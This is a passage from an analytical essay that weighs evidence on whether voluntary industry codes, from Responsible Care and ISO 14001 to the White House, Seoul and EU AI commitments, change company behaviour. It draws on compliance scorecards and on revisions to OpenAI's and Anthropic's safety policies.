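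The exact figure is less reliable than its direction. The earlier draft used a smaller sample of 2,735 plants, measured pollution per employee, and found no change on average, with increases of 7% to 9% in only a few versions of the analysis. All these studies found that joining Responsible Care did not reduce toxic emissions in the years when members graded themselves.

The programme did better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran again corrected for firms' reasons for joining and found that membership made accidents less likely. Members may have worked harder to prevent accidents than to cut pollution because an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas a slow release of chemicals mostly harms the neighbours.

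### Ski resorts, power companies and the Business Roundtable

In 2000, American ski resorts launched a voluntary environmental charter called Sustainable Slopes. High Country News' *Ski areas green image not backed by action* reports that 177 resorts had joined by the time two policy scholars, Jorge Rivera and Peter deLeon, examined it. The charter had no outside oversight, no specific standards and no penalties. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ski resorts not so green*, Rivera and deLeon found that participating resorts were less environmentally friendly than non-participants.

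SAM Magazine's *Academics areas differ on sustainable slopes* (2004) reports that the resorts disputed the data. The scores came from an environmental group's annual report cards on ski areas, which the industry said ignored many of the steps resorts had taken. The researchers answered that no other third-party information existed. A campaign group's grades may reflect its own priorities, such as opposing new ski runs, but the charter had not produced better data.

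Rivera and deLeon returned to the subject with Charles Koerber in *Is Greener Whiter Yet?* (2006), after the programme had run for five years. Members now did better than non-members at conserving natural resources, but the study found no evidence that they did better overall or in controlling pollution, limiting expansion or protecting wildlife. Saving water and energy also cuts a resort's bills, so resorts had more reason to follow this part of the charter than any other, even if they hadn't signed it.

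An average can also hide differences between signatories. Magali Delmas and Maria Montes-Sancho (2010) studied American power companies that had joined Climate Challenge, a voluntary government programme to reduce greenhouse gases. Participants as a group did not cut emissions significantly more than other power companies. But early joiners cut them more than late joiners, whose participation was largely symbolic. Early joiners had been under more political pressure, which may explain their larger cuts as much as the programme does. Late joiners could benefit from the good reputation others had already built for the programme, so observers of AI have a reason to look at early and late signatories separately.

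General statements of principle may attract an even less reliable group. In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a statement whose signatories committed to serving employees, customers and communities as well as shareholders. Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal compared these companies with others in their industries and found that the signatories had broken environmental and labour laws more often. This suggests that signing was a poor indicator of a responsible employer, but it does not show that signing made any company behave worse.

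### Clubs with a shared reputation

Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) found more encouraging results for ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. A company that adopts it sets up procedures for identifying its environmental duties, assigning responsibility for them and correcting failures, and an outside auditor certifies that the procedures exist. Potoski and Prakash found that certified American facilities complied better with air-pollution law than uncertified ones, after accounting for differences between facilities that sought certification and those that did not.

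They explain the result by treating a voluntary programme as a *club*, an arrangement whose benefits go only to members and don't run out when more members share them. The benefit here is a good reputation. Customers and regulators can't inspect every factory, so they give some credit to any company in the programme. Members earn this credit by doing more than the law requires.

But all members share the name, whether or not they helped to earn it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a club has 20 members and the promised work costs each of them $5 million. Each member's work adds $20 million to the value of the shared name, or $1 million per member. If everyone does the work, each member gains $20 million and spends $5 million, for a profit of $15 million. A member that stops doing the work saves $5 million but loses only $1 million, so its profit rises to $19 million. If every member reasons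 this way, no one does the work and the name becomes worthless.

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that an industry often bears the costs of failed self-regulation collectively. One company's accident can bring new laws for all of them, so each has an interest in safety across the industry but would prefer that others pay for it. This gives companies an incentive to *free ride*, as does bad publicity.

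In the example, a club can stop free riding if members who neglect the work face an expected penalty of more than $4 million. If an auditor has a 10% chance of catching them, the actual penalty would have to exceed $40 million. A smaller club may not need a penalty. If only three members shared the $20 million, each would gain $6.7 million from its own work and would do it even if the others didn't. The same can be true of a very large company in a big club, because it has such a large share of the industry's reputation. That fits King and Lenox's finding that large and well-known firms were more likely to belong to Responsible Care.

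Potoski and Prakash attribute ISO 14001's success to outside audits, even though the auditors' reports were not public. Their finding is also about compliance with the law, whereas the studies of Responsible Care measured emissions. A factory can obey the law and still emit as much as before. Procedures for tracking legal duties should make it easier to comply, and government inspectors were checking compliance anyway. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe economists as sharply divided over voluntary pollution programmes, with some finding them quite effective and others ineffective or even harmful.

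### Features of the programmes that worked

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King says effective programmes use pressure from outside the industry, from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. These programmes also need clear and impartial checks on members, often by third parties, and a forum where members can revise the rules.

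After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their reactors and press for improvements. According to a detailed study cited by King and Lenox, the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents. It could turn to a public regulator with the power to close a plant. It twice gave that regulator its own assessments, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The industry also had few companies, and regulation limited competition between them, so a careful company was less likely to lose business to a careless one.

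The codes with better results therefore had outside checks and the threat of real penalties, while most of those with worse results let companies grade themselves. This pattern is suggestive, but auditors weren't assigned to industries at random. Industries with strong regulators may be safer for other reasons and may also accept audits more easily. Responsible Care offers a cleaner comparison because it made outside certification compulsory in 2005, and *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* studies accidents before and after that change.

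Even without an auditor, members also kept some promises better than others. Chemical companies did better at preventing accidents, and ski resorts at saving resources, areas where neglect would have cost them money. This suggests that AI companies are more likely to keep promises to protect model weights from theft than promises to hold back a profitable model to protect the public.

### How far the evidence carries over to AI

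Few companies build the most advanced AI models, which makes the effect of signing very hard to measure. King and Lenox studied about 1,500 firms, most of them outside the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in their earlier draft that in concentrated industries almost all firms tend to adopt a code at the same time, which leaves no one to compare them with. Of the seven large American developers, only Meta stayed out of the EU Code's safety chapter. If Meta later had the worst safety record of the seven, that could easily be a coincidence, because a company picked at random has a one-in-seven chance of being the worst.

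However, the commitments may work better with fewer signatories. The Accord's six signatories can watch one another more easily than 160 chemical firms could, and each has a larger share of the industry's reputation to protect. Competition has the opposite effect, because AI developers race each other in a way that regulated power companies did not.

AI also changes too fast for the usual comparisons. The chemical studies followed plants for ten years or more and counted the same substances throughout. An AI developer may replace its leading model several times in two years, and each new model needs tests that did not exist when the company signed. Almost any developer tests for more dangers in 2026 than it did in 2023, whether it signed or not. To estimate how much testing a signer would have done without signing, researchers must project a trend from a few months of records, many of them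 private.

The most serious obstacle is the lack of an agreed measure of harm. Researchers could check Responsible Care because the law required both members and non-members to report their emissions of each chemical. King and Lenox remark that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no comparable public record, and the disasters that the frameworks are meant to prevent have mostly not happened, so their absence proves little. Observers tend to count published policies and test reports instead, so a company can improve its count by publishing more without changing its precautions.

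Honest reporting can make a company look worse. King and Lenox acknowledge that Responsible Care members may have seemed dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more fully. Similarly, an AI developer that searches hard for dangerous behaviour in its models and publishes what it finds will have more incidents on record than one that doesn't look. If signing encourages companies to search and disclose, signatories' records may seem to worsen while their conduct is improving.

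## What AI companies did after signing

Researchers checking whether AI companies kept their commitments have to rely mostly on what the companies publish about themselves. They know most about the White House commitments, which one team checked one by one, and the Seoul commitments, which had a deadline.

### The White House commitments, promise by promise

Wang and colleagues broke the eight promises of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a phrase from the text. For the promise to protect unreleased model weights, for example, they checked whether the company stores the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats, and whether it limits access to people whose jobs require it. A company earned a point for each indicator that a public document showed it had met.

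The team asked 30 questions about each of the 16 signatories, for a total of 480 items. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people awarding the same share of points at random would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues blame the disagreements largely on ambiguous wording and on uncertainty about how the promises apply to each company. The text doesn't specify, for example, what a company must do to count as protecting children.

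The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 80.0%. Apple scored lowest, with four points (13.3%).

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| All signatories | 16 | 53.3% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74.4% |
| Other signatories | 10 | 40.7% |
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
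| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members score 34 percentage points higher than other signatories, partly because two of the 30 indicators concern sharing information about risks, and belonging to the Forum was enough to earn both points. Without those two indicators, the gap is still about 30 percentage points.

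The July group scored higher than the September group, much as early joiners had a better record among American power companies. But the July group consists of the six companies now in the Forum plus Inflection, which scored 36.7%, below the September average. Comparing the July and September groups is therefore almost the same as comparing Forum members with non-members, and neither comparison can show whether a higher score goes with signing early, belonging to the Forum or simply being a leading developer. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect. Apple had only five months between signing and the end of the study, while every other company had more than fifteen.

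#### What a point or a zero shows

All 16 companies signed, but their scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The signature can't explain that difference, and an observer who knew only that a company had signed could not have predicted where in that range it would score.

The study doesn't measure the effect of signing either. It has no scores for companies that didn't sign and none from before July 2023, so OpenAI might have scored the same 83% even if the White House had never drafted the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did about each promise, perhaps six months after signing, partly so that outsiders can see what changed.

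A zero means that the team found no adequate public evidence; it does not prove a breach. Salesforce had carried out 19 internal red-teaming exercises, in which staff attack a system to find its weaknesses, but it scored zero for internal red-teaming because nothing it published showed that the exercises covered the risks named in the commitments. Adobe lost the same point for the same reason.

Points can also make a company look better than it should, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even where the company was also doing something that worked against it. Meta earned a point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

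Some companies received full marks for promises that didn't apply to them. Signatories averaged 92.2% on marking AI-generated content, the highest score for any promise, but half of them had no audio or image models and received the points by default. The eight companies that did have such models averaged about 84%. Palantir, a data-analysis company, received 14 points in total, seven of them for promises that the scorers thought didn't apply to it.

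The paper gives two averages for model-weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, because it counts Palantir in two ways. The scorers gave Palantir full marks for guarding frontier models because they judged that it did not develop any. The higher average includes those marks, while the lower one counts Palantir as zero. Leaving the company out gives about 18%.

Weight security has the lowest score of the eight promises by any of these counts. That seems to contradict the evidence from other industries, where companies did better on promises that also protected their own property. But a company that guards its weights well has a reason not to describe its protections. Wang and colleagues concede that complete openness could weaken security, but think most companies could disclose more, since at least one company met each of the three indicators. Public documents are a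 poor test of this promise because both careful and careless companies may publish little about it.

Companies did best at reporting what their models can do, with all 16 earning that point. Such reports also help sell the product, so the high rate of compliance may reflect how little the commitment required, as it can with treaties. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, access to their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

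### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul signatories had to publish their safety frameworks by 10 February 2025, when the French summit opened. Checking that a framework exists is easier than checking that a company red-teams its models properly. METR, a research non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI, keeps a list of published frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table combines a 2025 copy of that list with the December 2025 count in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

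| Status | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Policy on the earlier list | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Draft on the earlier list, full policy later | xAI |
| Nothing on the earlier list, policy by December 2025 | Nvidia |
| Related document, but no framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
| No policy by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

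Nvidia had joined only three days before the summit, so it had little time to write anything new. Two of the companies in the last row, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had no published framework in June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine AI developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks.

Nine days after the deadline, a watchdog group, The Midas Project (2025), announced that ten of the 16 original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B- for Anthropic. METR lists no severe-risk policy for six of the original 16, probably the same six that received an F. If so, the other four had published something that The Midas Project considered inadequate. Meta and xAI were among the companies it said fell short, although METR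 lists a policy for each. Ten of the original 16 had therefore published at least a draft, but only six had met The Midas Project's stricter standard.

In 2024, a Seoul signature was still evidence that a company would publish a policy. All twelve policies that METR counts come from signatories. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese developers that never signed, had published none by June 2026. The signature was far from conclusive, since eight of the 20 signatories had published no policy by the end of 2025.

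Signing may also have changed what some companies did. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three safety policies, and its list from the following year has eleven. The commitment's deadline is a natural explanation for the increase. But Anthropic and OpenAI had policies before they signed, and other companies may have been copying them or preparing for European law. Signing also made no apparent difference among the Chinese companies. Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax signed but published no policies, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, which didn't sign, published none either.

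### Having a policy and having a strong one

METR's comparison also records which policies contain the three things the central Seoul promise requires: a threshold, a rule for halting deployment and a rule for halting development. METR found capability thresholds (descriptions of what a model would have to be able to do before it posed a severe risk) in nine of the twelve policies. Nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Of the 20 companies that signed the promise, 12 published a policy, and only six published one with all three parts: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

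A company might set a kind of threshold that METR's category leaves out, so the count of six may slightly understate how many companies set thresholds. But some policies are largely about harms other than the catastrophes that the Seoul text was meant to address. METR lists the risks in Cohere's policy as malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure computer code, most of which are not catastrophes of that kind.

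Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, made a finer assessment of the same twelve companies' policies, scoring them against 65 weighted criteria. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, and took their criteria from established practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They give each company a score on each criterion, with a supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported an earlier round of SaferAI's scoring, in which 0% meant that a policy didn't mention a principle and 100% meant that the company handled it in an exemplary way.

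Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

| Part of the policy | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
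| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Whole policy | 18% | 54% |

A typical policy is a third as strong as the peer ceiling, which includes only things that at least one AI company has already put in writing. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural for a young industry without nuclear power's decades of practice, but this does not fully explain why policies fall so far short of what other AI companies have written. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow most easily from other industries. Only Anthropic described in detail a post like that of an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve policies scored zero on internal audit.

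Much of the weakness is in the wording. Most policies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause in development, and leave unclear who makes the final decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Limits often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition, so outsiders can't show that a company has exceeded them.

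These scores don't measure compliance with the Seoul commitments. A company could do everything the Seoul text requires and still score poorly, because the text doesn't require governance as strict as a nuclear plant's. A company could also write an excellent policy and ignore it, and Stelling and colleagues warn that documented commitments may not match practice. Anthropic and Cohere have both published policies, but the policies differ fourfold in strength, and reading them doesn't show whether either company follows its own.

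### The 2026 index and the EU Code

The Future of Life Institute assesses more than the written policies. For the July 2026 edition of its index, it collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, including safety tests, incidents, whistleblower protection and lobbying. It also surveyed the nine companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, deciding for themselves which indicators mattered most, and the institute averaged the grades.

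| Company | Overall grade and score | Grade for safety framework | Seoul commitments | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Signed | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | Signed | Refused |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | Signed | No public position |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | Not signed | No public position |
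| xAI | F (0.65) | D | Signed | Safety chapter only |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | Not signed | No public position |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | Signed | Signed |

Unlike the White House study, this index includes companies that didn't sign. The seven Seoul signatories average 1.45, on a scale where an A is 4.0, and the two non-signatories average 0.67. That is very little evidence to draw a conclusion from. Both non-signatories are Chinese and work under different laws, and Mistral came last despite signing everything. The comparison is also slightly circular, because the index counts signing the Seoul commitments and the EU Code among its indicators.

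Meta refused to sign the Code but came fourth, ahead of xAI, which signed the safety chapter, and Mistral, which signed the whole Code. This fits the view that Meta's refusal was weak evidence about its precautions. The four companies that signed in full average 1.82, but this average describes none of them well, because they have the three highest scores in the table and the lowest.

Mistral's F for its safety framework is based on public information. Mistral may have given the EU's AI Office a framework under the Code that outsiders have never read. Even if it did, it would still have broken its Seoul promise to publish one.

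No public scorecard comparable to the White House study rates each company's adherence to the Code. The closest evidence is a finding in the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which covers signatories and non-signatories together. Its reviewers judged that companies' safety practices fell below the Code's standard and lacked independent oversight, clear accounts of how a model could cause harm, measurable thresholds and definite triggers for new safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found much the same gaps.

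Anthropic came first in the index, in the SaferAI study and in the Midas Project's grades, and second in the White House study. This agreement is much weaker confirmation than four independent verdicts would be, because all the scorers relied heavily on documents that the companies had chosen to publish. The index also took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used some of SaferAI's evidence. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and must assume that official reports are true. Its reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier promises to pause, which Axios reported under the headline *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

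### A ladder of compliance evidence

Evidence of compliance is stronger when a company that ignored its promise would have had difficulty producing it. The table lists the evidence from easiest to hardest to produce.

| Evidence | What outsiders see | How a company could produce it without adhering |
|---|---|---|
| Its own statement | A claim that it keeps the promise | By judging itself generously |
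| A published document | Thresholds, procedures and duties | By writing vaguely, or by not following the document |
| An outside test | Someone else's findings about a model | By choosing a narrow test, or by ignoring the result |
| An audit | An outsider's opinion on whether the company followed its procedures | By setting undemanding procedures and following them |
| Conduct when compliance was expensive | A delayed, restricted or abandoned product | By exaggerating what it gave up |

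Companies often judge their own compliance generously. Salesforce claimed credit for encouraging outsiders to report flaws because it pays them to do so through a bug bounty. Wang and colleagues gave it no point because it had not said that the bounty covered its AI systems. Meta said that it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the scorers wanted information that was not already public.

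A company's statement about itself is more believable when it is unflattering, because the company has little reason to invent it. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI said that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. An observer can accept that answer more readily than Anthropic's answer, in the same survey, that it had put most of its safety framework into operation.

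Outsiders can hold a company to a document it has published, and in California that document now has some legal force. Stelling and colleagues explain that the state's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. That is a small sum for such a company, and what counts as a violation remains unclear. Because the law requires these companies to publish a framework, publishing one no longer shows that they were willing to.

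Outside testers may find problems that the company missed or would prefer not to mention. OpenAI leads the 2026 index on risk assessment partly because it works with a range of outside testers. In its survey, the institute also asks whether testers have financial or other ties to the company, since a tester that depends on a developer for income may hesitate to embarrass it. Even when testers are honest, their results describe the model and don't show whether the company would act on a bad result.

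An audit can compare what the company did with what its procedures required, but few policies provide for one. The index credits Anthropic with a commitment to third-party audits, but until an auditor reports, that commitment is only another published document. The auditor also needs specific requirements to check. If a policy requires the company to pause "as appropriate", an auditor can confirm little more than that someone considered a pause.

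How a company acts under pressure is the hardest evidence to fake, but an observer still has to ask who chose the sacrifice and which promise it served. Anthropic chose its training delay of November 2026. Earlier that year, it lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. That refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue to keep a limit it has set, but only indirect evidence about the shared frameworks, since none of them contains that limit. The suspension the government imposed on Anthropic in June may have been just as expensive, but it is not evidence of the company's commitment because Anthropic had no choice.

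This kind of evidence also exists only when a commitment has been tested. A signatory whose models have never come near any of its thresholds has had nothing to give up, so its clean record can't show whether it would have kept its word.

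## How a signature can outlast adherence

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' page listing the Seoul signatories records only one update since May 2024, which added names in February 2025. Over roughly the same period, the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists eight new versions, the last dated July 2026. Anthropic remained a signatory throughout, and would have remained one whether it was tightening its policy or abandoning it.

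### Why names stay on the list

A company signs a commitment once and never has to renew it, so it remains a signatory by doing nothing. To withdraw, it would have to tell someone, and journalists would ask which promise it no longer meant to keep, but it can cancel a safety test without announcing it.

In the earlier model of signing, a company that ignored its promise had a 10% chance of losing $100 million, an expected loss of $10 million. Suppose leaving openly would cost it $40 million in bad publicity. A company that has lost interest in the promise then does better to stay and keep quiet. It would leave only if the chance of exposure rose above 40%.

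Vague terms make it easier for a company to remain a signatory. The Seoul text is about "severe risks" but doesn't list them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that large-scale persuasion by AI didn't meet its criteria and moved it out of the framework, a change the Seoul text doesn't forbid.

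The word "frontier" is just as flexible. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". Other OpenAI models outperformed it on many benchmarks. The Seoul commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so OpenAI's reading is defensible. But under that reading, a company can release increasingly capable models that the commitments don't cover, as long as a stronger one exists.

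The officials who received the promise also leave office. Rishi Sunak's government co-hosted the Seoul summit and lost power that July. The UK government's announcement from the end of the summit now carries a banner attributing it to his administration. New ministers inherit their predecessors' laws, but they have less reason to press companies to keep promises made to a previous government.

Sociologists use the term *decoupling* for keeping a formal commitment in place while practice departs from it. The idea goes back to John Meyer and Brian Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because society regards them as proper, and gain legitimacy and resources by having them, whether or not the structures help with the work. When a structure conflicts with the work, an organisation can keep both by separating them. It then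 has a reason to avoid close inspection, which would reveal the gap.

Decoupling can happen without anyone lying. A company's policy staff may write a careful safety framework and believe in it, while a product team works to a launch date that leaves no time for the framework's tests. The theory predicts that companies will accept commitments more readily than inspections. Seven of twelve AI companies' policies scored zero for internal audit, which fits that prediction, although a young industry may also lack auditors for more ordinary reasons.

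### Three years on an unchanged list

A small model with invented numbers shows how quickly a list of signatories can become out of date. Suppose 100 companies sign a shared framework and 80 adhere at first. Each year, a quarter of those still adhering lapse, and none resume. In one version, no company leaves the list. In the other, half of all signatories that aren't adhering withdraw at the end of each year.

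| | Companies still adhering | Names on the list if nobody leaves | Chance that a listed company adheres | Names on the list with withdrawals | Chance that a listed company adheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 80 | 100 | 80% | 100 | 80% |
| After one year | 60 | 100 | 60% | 80 | 75% |
| After two years | 45 | 100 | 45% | 63 | 72% |
| After three years | 34 | 100 | 34% | 48 | 70% |

Suppose 100 companies sign a commitment and 80 of them adhere to it at first. In the first year, 20 of those 80 lapse, so 40 signatories no longer adhere or never did. If half of those 40 withdraw, 80 signatories remain, 60 of which adhere. If companies keep lapsing and withdrawing at the same rates each year, the chance that a remaining signatory adheres levels off at two-thirds, whereas it would keep falling towards zero if none withdrew.

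Both versions have the same number of adhering companies each year, so the withdrawals make the list more accurate without making anyone safer. The government that organised the framework might still prefer the version without withdrawals, because a list that shrinks from 100 names to 48 looks like a failure.

No one knows how quickly AI companies stop adhering to their commitments. If a tenth of adhering companies stopped each year, a company on the unchanged list would have a 58% chance of still adhering after three years. If half did, the chance would be 10%. Withdrawals make the remaining signatures more informative only if companies that have stopped adhering are more likely to withdraw. If half of all signatories left each year for reasons unrelated to adherence, 12 or 13 companies would remain after three years, and each would have a 34% chance of adhering.

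An announcement can be as informative as a withdrawal. Suppose the lapsed companies that would have left stay on the list but publicly admit that they have changed course. An observer who reads the admissions can exclude those companies and have the same 70% confidence in the rest, while someone who reads only the list is back to 34% confidence.

### OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals

In the same April 2025 update to its framework, OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reports that critics of the update singled out this line.

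Under the framework, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival has released or developed such a system before lowering its own safeguards. It may then lower them only if it judges that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

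OpenAI's reason is that a rival's release could raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce that risk. If anyone can get help building a weapon from a rival's unguarded model, guarding OpenAI's model protects fewer people. The argument is reasonable for one company considered alone, but it ties that company's standard to its least careful competitor. For example, if the rival's safeguards rated 3 out of 10, OpenAI could cut its own from 9 to 4 and still be more protective than the rival, limited only by its own judgement about overall risk.

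The Seoul text permitted OpenAI to add the clause because OpenAI published the revision with reasons. OpenAI (2025) had also said two months earlier, in its progress report for the French summit, that an update was coming.

OpenAI could breach the Seoul commitments by using the clause. The Seoul thresholds concern the severe risks "posed by a model or system", and signatories may proceed only if they judge that the remaining risk stays below those thresholds. The text makes no exception for a company whose rival has done something worse. OpenAI could reply that the text also lets companies define thresholds using "deployment contexts" and "other relevant risk factors", and that a rival's product is one of these. That reading is strained, but the wording is loose enough to allow it. Whether OpenAI would be in breach therefore depends on how it had defined its thresholds and how far it lowered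 its safeguards.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic made a larger change ten months later. It had described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic aspires to the industry-wide measures but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

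The new policy commits Anthropic to delay its work for safety in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. For now, Anthropic defines these as models that can compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
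- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

The policy doesn't promise a delay in the most likely difficult case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless.

#### The company's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) adds that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high, and more powerful models are available by the time a long laboratory study is finished. Anthropic also blames a political climate that favours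 competitiveness over safety, and doubts that any company could meet the highest security standards without government help.

In the announcement, Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure and defined the later safeguards to be easy to satisfy. It rejected this option because it thought it would undermine the spirit of the policy. Choosing it would have been a clear case of decoupling, and far fewer people would have noticed.

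Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for GovAI, point out that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that it had passed a threshold, because passing one could have forced it into expensive precautions or a pause. They were critical of the new version at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow in practice.

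The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. The original 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic adopted that version in October 2024, five months after it signed the Seoul commitments, and put the exception in a footnote. Many readers still believed the pledge was binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them. Much of the surprise in February 2026 was about this exception, which had been public for sixteen months.

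#### The Seoul promise not to build

Version 3.0 may be compatible with the Seoul promise not to build a model that can't be made safe enough, depending on how one phrase is read. Under the text announced by the UK and Republic of Korea governments, the companies' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" may evolve, and the promise not to build is in paragraph IV. On a generous reading, the promise is itself one of these approaches, so a company may revise it as long as it explains why. Anthropic explained its change at length, so this reading would permit it.

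A stricter and more natural reading is that a company may change how it sets thresholds or tests models, but must still keep its promise to stop. Paragraph IV uses the word "commit", and paragraph VI requires companies to adhere to the commitments in the first five paragraphs. The UK government also said in its press release that the companies had "committed" not to build such models, and this promise would hardly have been worth announcing if a signatory could revise it away.

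Version 3.0 followed the Seoul procedure for making changes, but probably no longer contains everything that paragraph IV requires. The change isn't evidence that Anthropic has built or released a model it had promised not to. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others race ahead, had not yet arisen. If it does arise, the new policy requires Anthropic to publish reports on its models' risks and to acknowledge when those risks are significant in absolute terms, even if they are small relative to the risks from competitors' models. Outsiders could then compare Anthropic's account with the Seoul text.

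Because Anthropic revised its policy publicly in February 2026, outsiders could lower their estimate of the chance that it would pause alone. If its leaders had made the same decision privately and left the policy unchanged, outsiders might have learned of it only when a dangerous model was already on sale. Anthropic also publishes marked-up copies showing the changes in most versions, but not in version 3.0, which was a complete rewrite.

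But Anthropic drew the criticism because it announced the change, and a company that quietly stopped intending to keep its promise would have drawn none. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's case began with a missing document. AI developers usually publish a *model card*, a report on how they built and tested a model, when they release it. On 9 April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, although the company said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The campaign group behind PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* compiled a timeline, which other reporting extends to August:

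| Date in 2025 | What Google did |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Let anyone use an "experimental" version free of charge, with no published information on safety testing |
| 3 April | Explained that it had published no model card because the release was experimental |
| 16 April | Published a model card, which did not mention outside testing |
| 28 April | Added that outside testers had taken part, without naming them |
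| Late June | Published a longer report, still without naming them |
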